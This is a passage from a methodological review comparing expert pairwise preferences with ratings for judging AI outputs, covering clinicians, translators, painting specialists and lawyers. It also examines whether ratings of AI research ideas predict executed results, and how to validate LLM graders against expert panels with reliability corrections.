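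Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. Their results for individual comparisons don't support this well. For about 5,000 comparisons, they checked whether the clinician had rated the preferred answer higher or lower than the rejected one:

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Same rating | Preferred answer rated lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
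| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

The paper emphasises that on each criterion the preferred answer was rated no better than the other in 39% to 46% of cases. But most of these cases are ties, which aren't mistakes. If both answers are harmless, a clinician should give them the same harmlessness rating and choose between them on other grounds. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer they rated less harmful in 93% of cases (54.0 / 58.0). For accuracy, the figure is 97%. This agreement between ratings and preferences is probably inflated, because the same clinician gave both and may have wanted them to match.

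The researchers also tried to predict clinicians' choices from different kinds of information. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness predicted them slightly less well than a group of "surface" features (0.55 against 0.59, on a measure where 0 means no better than a model without any features). But this group includes length, clarity and the clinicians' ratings of completeness, which is more than a surface feature because an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign.

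#### Rankings of whole models

Preference is a much worse guide to how often a model fails. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first by preference, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3, which ranked eleventh.

The rank correlation between a model's place in the preference ranking and its rate of harmlessness failures, calculated from the 12 models in the main table, is about 0.06, which is almost no relationship. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. One of the article's figures gives −0.64 for preference and harmlessness failures, which would be a strong relationship, but the failure rates in the table don't produce that number.

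The models faced different tasks, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that clinicians prefer unsafe answers. Models that can read images often had to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians marked 89.9% of the answers to these tasks as failures on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. Hard tasks raise a model's failure rate but needn't lower its win rate, because its opponent answers the same question.

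A chatbot that only interprets electrocardiograms could beat most of its rivals and still fail far more often than one that only answers questions about hormones, even if the safer answer won every comparison. Elhassan and colleagues warn readers about the different tasks, but their conclusion still contrasts the most preferred model's 18.0% failure rate with 7.2% for a "more conservative" one. That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked second by preference.

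They propose reversing any comparison in which the clinician rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then ranking the models again. Judging by the contradiction rates, this would reverse at most about 6% of comparisons. They also recommend reporting failure rates directly, which is more useful as long as every model answers the same questions.

The analysis also treats the ratings as the standard, but no one checked them against patients' outcomes, and the clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness. So when a clinician's rating and preference conflict, either could be wrong.

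### Do experts agree more when they compare?

Other experiments have mostly measured agreement rather than correctness. In 2010, Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated texts. Most of the judges were linguistics students. When they judged clarity, comparisons produced better agreement than ratings and more statistically significant differences between systems in all three pairs. But in two of the pairs, the comparison version had far more trials, which by itself makes significant differences easier to find. In the third pair, which had equal numbers of trials, comparisons produced more significant differences than ratings in clarity (26 against 19) but fewer in fluency (24 against 27).

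#### Translators

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators judged Chinese–English and English–German translations in three formats: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, or only saying which of two was better and whether it was much better. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats.

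| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | 100% | about 120% | about 40% |

To compare agreement fairly, Song and colleagues converted every judgement into "first better", "second better" or "equal". Agreement rose very little when raters chose the better translation. It rose a lot only when they marked errors side by side in the English–German texts. That format is closer to rating than to choosing, since each translation still gets its own score.

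Seeing both translations made the translators more consistent. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67.5% of the time if they saw them together. Seeing them together also led translators to mark fewer errors in total, but more major errors of meaning (3,027 against 2,120). This number rose partly because translators put the same errors in a different category. But the researchers also reviewed a sample from one system and found many errors of meaning that translators had missed when they saw one translation at a time.

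All three formats ranked the two systems the same way in nine of the ten pairs the researchers tested, and the difference in the tenth was too small to be sure of. A team that only wants to know which of two translation systems is better could therefore use the quickest format. The experiment can't show which format is most accurate, because it had no outside standard. Practice may explain some of the gains, since the raters made the one-at-a-time judgements in 2023 and the others in 2024.

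#### Painting specialists

Specialists in Chinese painting agreed noticeably more when they compared paintings than when they rated them, although they were judging art and not AI suggestions. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting. They rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and later compared the same paintings in pairs.

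Some experts were much harsher than others, with average ratings from 2.30 to 3.65. The researchers therefore measured how well the experts agreed on the order of the paintings, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone has the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons were also better at separating paintings that the experts had placed in high, medium and low groups after a discussion (92% against 86%).

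The comparisons took about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. For each quality, a specialist rated a painting once but saw it in about 24 comparisons, so we would expect the comparisons to give a more stable order. In 108 hours, the specialists could have made about 15 times as many ratings as they did.

Agreement on single judgements is a fairer test. Zhao and colleagues turned each specialist's ratings into choices between the same pairs, then measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the choices derived from ratings.

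This is the best evidence from these studies that experts agree more when they compare. Some of the gap may come from the five-point scale, which ties any two paintings with the same score. The specialists also knew the paintings better when they compared them, because they had already rated them all.

Zhao and colleagues recommend combining the formats. They used comparisons to put the paintings in order, then fixed the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on. Two ways of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.28 points on average without these fixed points and by 0.16 with them. A team rating AI suggestions could do the same, although any error in the ratings of the few items used to fix the scale would carry over to the other scores.

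#### Students who judged everything twice

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no clear gain from comparing answers over rating them individually. The judges were 33 graduate students in computer science with no special expertise in the topics. Two students judged each of 720 conversations, which had two possible chatbot answers each. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which was better and by how much.

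Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. When the researchers turned the ratings into choices, the figures were 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for preferences. They found no evidence that preference data is higher quality, although developers collecting data to train chatbots usually assume it is.

A student's two ratings implied the same choice as their stated preference in only 60% of cases, and the opposite choice in 12%. In the rest, the student had no preference in one of the formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, but no student repeated the same format, so the discrepancies may instead be occasion noise.

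The clinicians on MOOVE contradicted themselves on any one criterion in only 2% to 4% of cases. They rated specific qualities, whereas the students rated overall quality, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the difference may be partly because the students gave their two judgements at separate times. Researchers who collect ratings and preferences in one session will probably overestimate how consistent the formats are.

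It isn't clear why the painting specialists gained from comparing and the students didn't. Two paintings may be easier to take in together than two texts. The instructions also differed. The specialists received written descriptions of each quality, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined.

### Language models as judges

Experiments on automatic graders, rather than people, have given conflicting results. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang and colleagues found that all eight language models they tested matched the intended order more often when comparing than when filling in the checklists. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% of comparisons, but its checklist scores matched it only 46.5% of the time. An earlier experiment, which they describe as the most directly related to theirs, found that comparing makes automatic graders easier to mislead. Adding features that a grader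 is biased toward but that are unrelated to quality flipped its preferences in about 35% of cases and its separate scores in only 9%.

These results are compatible if length was one of those features. A grader biased toward long answers would do very well on legal answers where the longer ones were meant to be better, and badly on answers full of padding. This is only a guess, because Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths for the lawyers but not for the automatic graders.

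The checklists also failed for different reasons with people and models. GPT-5.4 deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent answers and 1.9 from intermediate ones, perhaps because longer answers contain more to criticise. Without the deductions, its average score was higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the lawyers, the same change raised the figure only from 57% to 63%. An experiment with automatic graders is therefore a poor way to find out which format suits human experts.

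### Which format did better at what

The experiments with human judges used such different people and standards that averaging their results would make little sense.

| Study | Who judged | Standard | Comparisons did better at | Ratings did better at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | The order the researchers built into the AI answers | Recovering that order, and speed | Recording which criteria an answer missed |
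| Elhassan and colleagues | At least 736 clinicians | The clinicians' own ratings | Not tested, because the ratings were the standard | Showing how often a model fails |
| Song and colleagues | Professional translators | None, only agreement and consistency | Speed when only choosing, and consistency when marking errors side by side | Recording individual errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | 15 specialists in Chinese painting | Mostly agreement, plus three rough quality groups | Agreement on the order | Total time, and fixing the scale |
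| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 computer science students | None, only agreement | No clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| Belz and Kow | Mostly linguistics students | None, only agreement and significant differences | Clarity in all three pairs of experiments | Fluency in one pair |

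## Do high ratings predict results?

The experiments on ratings and comparisons checked expert judgements against each other or against an order the researchers had built in. None of them tested whether a suggestion worked, which requires someone to carry it out, and preferably to carry out some badly rated suggestions too. The best evidence involving human experts comes from research on language models, where an experiment may take weeks instead of years.

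### A hundred researchers judge an AI's ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 104 language-technology researchers wrote or reviewed ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Forty-nine wrote an idea and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now very dated. The system produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked the roughly 200 that were distinct. A language model then rewrote the human and AI ideas in one style. In a small test, experts guessed the source correctly only half the time, so the blinding seems to have worked much better than in the radiotherapy study.

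On a scale from 1 to 10, AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84. The difference was significant whether the researchers treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the independent units. Human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot.

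The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. A high overall rating therefore mostly meant that the reviewer found the idea new and exciting, and had little to do with whether anyone could carry it out.

The reviewers also agreed little with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% and 71.9% at two AI conferences, whose reviewers read finished papers with results.

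Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, reanalysed the ratings of 98 of these ideas. When they split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. Most ideas had only two reviewers, so each half was usually one person. After a Spearman–Brown adjustment to the full number of reviewers, the reliability of the feasibility scores was 0.22 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.47). The reviewers may have agreed about feasibility little more than they would have by chance.

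### Forty-three ideas carried out

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested the ideas by having people carry them out. Forty-three researchers each received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, without knowing its source. Twenty-four ideas came from the AI and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know the source either, then wrote 181 reviews of the projects.

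| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall of AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more between the two reviews than scores for the human ideas, on all four measures. For effectiveness, the first reviewers predicted whether the method would work, while the second group saw the results. On the second group's scale, 3 meant "mostly on par" with existing methods and 5 meant mixed results. On average, neither the AI ideas nor the human ideas worked well. The human ideas kept their score because the first reviewers had expected less of them.

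### 181 reviews or 43 projects

Whether the human ideas turned out better than the AI ideas depends on what counts as one observation.

| After execution | Human ideas | AI ideas | p-value, 181 reviews | p-value, 43 projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.93 | 4.73 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Excitement | 4.52 | 3.90 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 4.84 | 4.12 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Soundness | 5.38 | 4.73 | 0.01 | not given |
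| Overall | 4.00 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

(The averages are over reviews, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.)

If a method fails to beat its rivals, four or five reviewers read about the same failure and all give it a low score, even though the method failed only once. The test on 181 reviews treats each low score as separate evidence about AI ideas, so it overstates how much the study observed. Because the conclusion is about ideas, the right sample size is 43, the number of ideas.

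The first test was also one-sided, covering only whether AI ideas scored lower, while the second was two-sided, which doubles the p-value. Halving the p-values in the last column still leaves them all at 0.09 or more. The study therefore doesn't establish that human ideas gave better results, and Si and colleagues say they lack the statistical power to confirm it.

The gap between the two columns also indicates how much the reviewers agreed, because counting reviews separately distorts the results more when reviews of the same project are similar. A rough calculation from the published p-values and standard deviations gives a single reviewer's reliability as about 0.5 for effectiveness and 0.2 for novelty. If these estimates are right, seeing results helped experts agree on whether a method had worked, but they still disagreed about how new it was.

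### Why the AI ideas lost more

The researchers' explanation is that the first reviewers missed flaws that became obvious later, and their reading of the reviews supports this. Before the ideas were carried out, some reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. Afterwards, reviewers commented much more on weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The person carrying out one AI idea discovered that it relied on data that didn't exist, the same kind of error as the invented drug in the hospital-alert study.

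Some of the AI ideas' appeal also came from plans that were too expensive to carry out. One idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised that choice. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main result.

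Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of scores that were high partly by luck to drop when someone measures again. In the full 2024 study, the average idea scored 5.10 for expected effectiveness if a human wrote it and about 5.5 if the AI did. But the ideas that people went on to execute had averaged 4.83 and 6.00. The AI ideas in this sample had unusually flattering scores and the human ideas unusually poor ones. If both differences were pure luck, new ratings would have closed the gap by about 0.75 points even without any experiments:

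(6.00 − 5.52) + (5.10 − 4.83) = 0.48 + 0.27 = 0.75

That is about 40% of the extra fall of 1.83. The remaining 1.1 points or so need another explanation. Because assignment was random, the odd sample is most likely due to chance. Dropout may also have contributed, since only 43 of the 66 people who began the task finished it. Nearly all who left gave personal reasons, but people may find it easier to give up on an idea that isn't working.

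A harsher second panel may explain why even human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, but it can't by itself explain the difference between AI and human ideas, because it would have lowered the scores of both. Including some of the original proposals, without results, in the second round would have been a useful check. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a survey with a similar control, in which every wave of ratings includes the same human-written idea.

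The second score is also an expert opinion. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, even though running an experiment can't change how similar a method is to earlier work. Luck in the first ratings doesn't explain the drop, since the executed ideas had novelty scores close to the average for their group. Perhaps the finished papers made similar earlier work easier to spot, or disappointing results made the ideas look less original. In either case, the later scores reflect more than the experimental results. The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring those results, because reviewers based it on what the papers reported.

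The evidence is good that reviewers overrated these AI ideas relative to the human ones. The error is probably closer to one point than to two.

### Right on average, wrong one by one

A team choosing among suggestions needs to know whether the higher-rated ones do better, which it can't learn from average scores. The average for human ideas hardly changed, from 4.83 to 4.78, but the correlation between an idea's expected effectiveness and its later score was only 0.02. The first ratings were therefore about right on average but gave almost no indication of which ideas would score higher later.

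For AI ideas, the correlation between earlier and later reviewers' ratings was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, so ideas that the earlier reviewers found more exciting tended to get lower excitement ratings later. With 24 ideas, these figures are very imprecise, and the 95% intervals run from about −0.25 to 0.54 for effectiveness and from −0.64 to 0.09 for excitement. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require executing about 85 ideas, which would take nearly 9,000 hours at 103 hours each.

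Low reliability also puts a ceiling on these correlations:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

Ratings with a reliability of 0.22, like the feasibility scores, could not correlate above √0.22 = 0.47 on average with even a perfectly measured outcome. For the novelty scores, with a reliability of 0.42 after the same adjustment, the ceiling would be about 0.64. More reviewers per idea would raise the ceiling, but they wouldn't improve prediction if experts in general can't foresee which ideas will work.

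*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could predict benchmark results, rather than a second round of opinions. For each of 45 pairs of methods from published papers, five researchers who knew the topic judged which method had won on more benchmarks. The majority was right for 22 pairs (48.9%). The study used a difficult set of pairs, and with so few of them, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

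The experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. They sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote helps determine the majority, so even five people tossing coins would each match it 69% of the time.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with access to related papers, picked the winner in 77% of the 1,585 test pairs. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%) and had 63.6% accuracy on ideas from the execution study. Written descriptions therefore contain some information about what will work, even if these experts couldn't use it in the nine minutes they spent on average per judgement.

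### Newer systems and measured results

The execution study tested ideas from one system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results can't be applied to current models. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with software that turns ideas into code and runs them. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 proposed changes to two training procedures, received the results and proposed more changes. For one procedure, the best idea raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, close to the 68.8% reached by the best student entry in a Stanford course. For the other, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

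These results were measured, but they are the best of hundreds of attempts, whereas the ideas in the execution study were typical of those that had come through a ranking. They also provide no evidence about ratings, because the software kept ideas according to their results, without expert scores.

A newer study does compare judgements with outcomes, although all the judges are AI models. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. Each model worked both alone and as a team. It ranked its five proposals and estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set. Other AI systems then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and completed all but three. This matters because researchers who test only their favourite suggestions never find out whether the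 rejected ones would have done better.

The models' forecasts contained some information. Kanke scored them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't). The average was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the typical pass rate. A model's top choice was the experiment that three AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. The auditors knew the results when they judged value, so their verdicts are no more independent of the outcome than the human reviewers'.

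Passing the threshold was a poor measure of success. Four sets of proposals tested the same hypothesis about prediction errors, and the reviewing models judged that all four results supported it. Three sets used a threshold of 5 percentage points' difference and passed, while the fourth used 8 and failed. Among the sound experiments that missed their threshold, half still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A rating of "useful" could therefore be correct for an experiment that missed its threshold.

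Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested whether judging candidates in advance helps when there is only enough computing time to run some of them. Letting a model choose candidates using only the plans, code and earlier results raised the average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting it also run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729.

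Ratings of feasibility have a mixed record. In *HARPA* (2025), experts rated one system's proposals as more feasible than another's, and software carried them out successfully nearly twice as often (20 times against 11). A run counted as successful if it followed the proposed experiment faithfully, whatever the result, which is what feasibility should predict. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of two newer systems, AI judges rated one system's ideas as less feasible, but its ideas won more often when the same software ran them. However, the researchers point out that the judged ideas were not the ones executed. Neither study shows that a particular idea is more likely to succeed if it is rated more feasible.

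Other recent work deliberately does not measure results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers for 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and the model Fable 5 matched 60% of those preferences. A model with a perfect score would share these researchers' taste, including any mistakes they make about what works.

The cost of testing a suggestion is falling quickly in this field. Each project in the execution study cost roughly $2,700, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Kanke's single-model runs cost about $15 for five experiments, including the time spent thinking of them. Those experiments were far smaller, with a limit of 45 minutes each, but when a trial costs about $3, it makes little sense to pay an expert to predict the result.

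### What acceptance shows

Researchers can't easily try everything in medicine, so many studies count how often clinicians accept a suggestion. This count looks more objective than a rating because it records what people did. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists each reported on 50 chest X-rays twice, once with AI help and once without. The AI suggested the next few words in grey, and the radiologist could press Tab to accept them or keep typing.

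| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions accepted | 68% | 66% | 41% |
| Change in writing time with AI | −27% | −11% | +9% |
| Rating of the gain in speed (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Match with findings in the original report, without AI (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| The same, with AI | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

All three radiologists worked with the same model and the same X-rays, so the gap between 68% and 41% reflects differences between the radiologists at least as much as the suggestions. A radiologist with a settled way of phrasing reports may reject a correct sentence because they would word it differently.

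The ratings didn't match the time saved either. Radiologist 3 rated the gain in speed 4 out of 5 but took 9% longer with the AI. That slowdown could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a 30% loss to an 11% gain. Radiologist 2 gave the highest rating but saved less time than Radiologist 1, whose saving was the only statistically significant one.

Acceptance doesn't prove that a suggestion is good, because pressing Tab takes less effort than checking. A radiologist may accept a plausible sentence about something they haven't looked at closely, and the log records it the same way as one they checked carefully. The tool also showed only suggestions with fairly high model confidence, which raises the acceptance rate but hides the cases where the model produced nothing useful. Many accepted words may also be routine phrases that any radiologist would have typed anyway.

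The study's best check on quality was whether the reports mentioned the same main findings as the original ones. The average match was 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI, the wording became slightly but significantly more similar to the original reports, possibly because the model had learned from reports in the same collection. The AI may have changed how the radiologists wrote without changing what they found. A program compared the findings automatically, and no panel checked the reports for mistakes that could harm a patient.

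Pellegrini and colleagues' most impressive figure, an 18% time saving with AI on complex reports, also needs caution. They sorted the reports by how long each took without AI, so the "complex" group included any that took long because of an interruption or a slow start. Those would have been quicker the second time even without help. Reports that had gone unusually fast would have been slower, and the other group did take 13% longer with AI. This is regression to the mean again, and it could have produced much of the pattern. When the researchers instead sorted by the number of findings in the X-ray, which avoids the problem, the largest saving was for X-rays with a single finding.

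### What a rater cannot see

A rater sees a suggestion and perhaps some background, but whether the suggestion works also depends on things the rater isn't shown. One example is the proposal to add biologic agents to the vaccine alert, which experts rated 4.4 for usefulness. The details in the table are invented.

| What the rater cannot see | How it could undo the suggestion | What could check it |
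| --- | --- | --- |
| Local constraints | Another clinic gives the drugs, so they never appear in the hospital's records | Run the new alert silently on past orders and count how many risky ones it catches |
| Later effects | Clinicians get more warnings and start dismissing all of them | Track the share of dismissed warnings, and the number of risky vaccinations, for several months |
| Omitted alternatives | A pharmacist's check before each live vaccine would prevent more errors | Assign clinics at random to the new alert, the old one or the pharmacist's check |

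Experts who know the hospital can foresee some of these effects. The clinicians in the alert study had the full logic of each alert, and a rater could have asked where the drug records come from. Later effects are harder to foresee because they depend on how hundreds of other people react.

It is easy to forget to test alternatives to a suggestion, because the suggestion can appear to succeed without adding anything. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three radiation biology hypotheses from an AI system called Kosmos, with mixed results. One hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes predicts survival in prostate cancer. But randomly chosen sets of genes involved in cell division also predicted survival, so the 12 genes probably had no special importance. Someone who tested only the proposed set would have counted it as a success.

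Using several outcome measures is safer than relying on one. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) recommends judging AI's effect on discovery by expert assessment, actual adoption, later experiments and long-term influence. Adoption is the weakest evidence of quality among these, for the reasons the radiology study illustrates. The same article warns that scientists may prefer ideas that are familiar or easy to pursue, so popularity can reflect convenience.

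A hospital that adopts only suggestions rated 4 or higher can see how often those suggestions fail, but not whether suggestions rated 3 would have done just as well. It therefore learns very little about how well its raters predict results. To find out more, it could also try a few randomly chosen suggestions with middling ratings, as long as no expert has flagged them as dangerous.

It would also help to ask experts for forecasts that can be checked against results. An expert could state the probability that the vaccine suggestion will cut risky vaccine orders by at least a fifth within six months, whereas a usefulness rating of 4 predicts no specific result. For a forecast of 80%, the squared error is 0.04 if the cut happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After 50 or so suggestions, the hospital would have some idea whose forecasts deserve attention. It should set the threshold beforehand and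 also record the size of the change, because otherwise a 19% cut would count the same as no cut.

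## Checking an automatic grader against a few experts

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often collect only a small sample. They have a language model score the same sample, show that its scores resemble the experts', and let the model score everything else. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people in distress, had two clinically trained annotators rate 60 responses and two language models rate about 9,000. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that its best automatic grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, with a tiny fraction of the time and money.

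Researchers usually justify using a model as a grader on the grounds that it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. This is a sensible standard if both figures are calculated in the same way. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behaviour, the model's kappa with individual annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76. But many studies compare the experts with each other in pairs and the model with the experts' average, which gives the model an advantage.

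### Sixteen managers and one model

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) had 16 managers rate AI advice on ten business scenarios. Each manager gave 40 scores, rating the advice for each scenario from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same advice. The rank correlation averaged 0.158 between pairs of managers and was 0.715 between Claude's scores and the managers' average.

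The article concludes that Claude matches the experts' combined opinion more consistently than any single expert matches another. This is not literally true, because the highest correlation between two managers was 0.88. The larger problem is that 0.715 measures Claude's agreement with the managers' combined opinion, while 0.158 is the reliability of a single manager's scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 16 managers has a reliability of about 0.75.

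Suppose a seventeenth manager joins who is exactly as good a rater as the others. The newcomer's scores would correlate at 0.158 with those of any one colleague, but with the average of all 16 they would correlate at

√(0.158 × 0.75) = 0.34

So an ordinary manager would also appear to agree with the panel twice as well as its members agree with each other. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings by 80 people. Single-rater reliability was 0.371, but one rater's scores correlated at 0.62 with the panel's average, close to the 0.60 the formula predicts.

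Chi and colleagues warn about this effect. On whether a response endorsed the user's view of events, their two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.40 with each other, while the models reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Chi and colleagues say this doesn't mean the models outperformed the experts. On how soothing a response was, the experts reached 0.80 with each other, and the models reached 0.67 and 0.72 with the average. The models probably did worse than an expert there, since they scored lower despite the advantage of being compared with an average.

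### Leaving out one expert at a time

To compare an automatic grader with experts fairly, researchers can set one expert aside, average the other experts' scores, and check how well the omitted expert and the grader each match that average. They then repeat this for every expert.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but the formula gives an estimate. A typical manager's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so Claude's 0.715 is about twice that, rather than four and a half times. Claude probably predicted the managers' average better than a typical manager could, but how much better is uncertain. If the 40 observations were independent, the 95% interval for 0.715 would run from 0.52 to 0.84, but they come from only ten scenarios, so the true interval is wider.

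In other studies the grader did worse than an expert. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts had rated. One expert's scores correlated at 0.761 with the average of the other two, while the best grader's correlated at 0.550 with the average of all three. The experts' figure is probably too high, because the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones. The graders were also older models.

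*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a grader built on GPT-5, which matched the average of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals did. The grader did about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants, a useful way to express its value.

#### A formal test, and how a useless grader could pass

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned the leave-one-out comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. For each item, researchers check whether the model or the omitted rater came closer to the remaining raters. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the raters. Researchers can allow for the model's lower cost, so that it can pass even if it is slightly worse. In *LEXam* (2025),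 a set of law exam questions, a combination of models beat all three legal experts on 50 items without any allowance.

A grader's closeness to the experts can be misleading when the experts agree poorly with each other. Let v be the variance of one expert's scores and r the single-rater reliability, and ignore differences in severity. The average squared difference between two experts' scores is then 2(1 − r)v. A grader that gives every suggestion the overall average score has an average squared difference of v from an expert. When r is below 0.5, this useless grader is closer to an expert than another expert is. This may be one reason *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts the test for raters who don't share items, advises against using its version when human agreement is very low.

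The managers' ratings show the same problem. Claude's score was within one point of their average in 57.5% of cases. A grader that gave everything a 4 would not separate good advice from bad, yet it would have scored within one point in at least 80% of cases. The managers' 40 average scores have a mean of 4.58 and can't exceed 5, so at most eight of them can be below 3.

Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how harshly each grader scores. Claude's scores averaged 3.53, more than a point below the managers' 4.58. Claude could still help rank pieces of advice, but a company that adopts anything scored 4 or higher would make very different decisions using Claude's scores than using its managers' scores. Researchers should report both the correlation and the difference in average scores.

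### Correcting for unreliable ratings

The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if the experts' scores contained no random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the expert scores)

For the managers, this gives 0.715 / √0.75 = 0.83, an estimate of how well Claude would match the average of an unlimited number of similar managers. (A fuller version also divides by the square root of the grader's own reliability. This is a mistake when judging a grader for practical use, because its users will get its scores with their errors included.)

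The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The reliability has to describe the scores that the researchers compared with the model's. If they used the experts' average, they need the reliability of that average.
- Each expert's errors have to be independent of the other experts' errors and of the model's.
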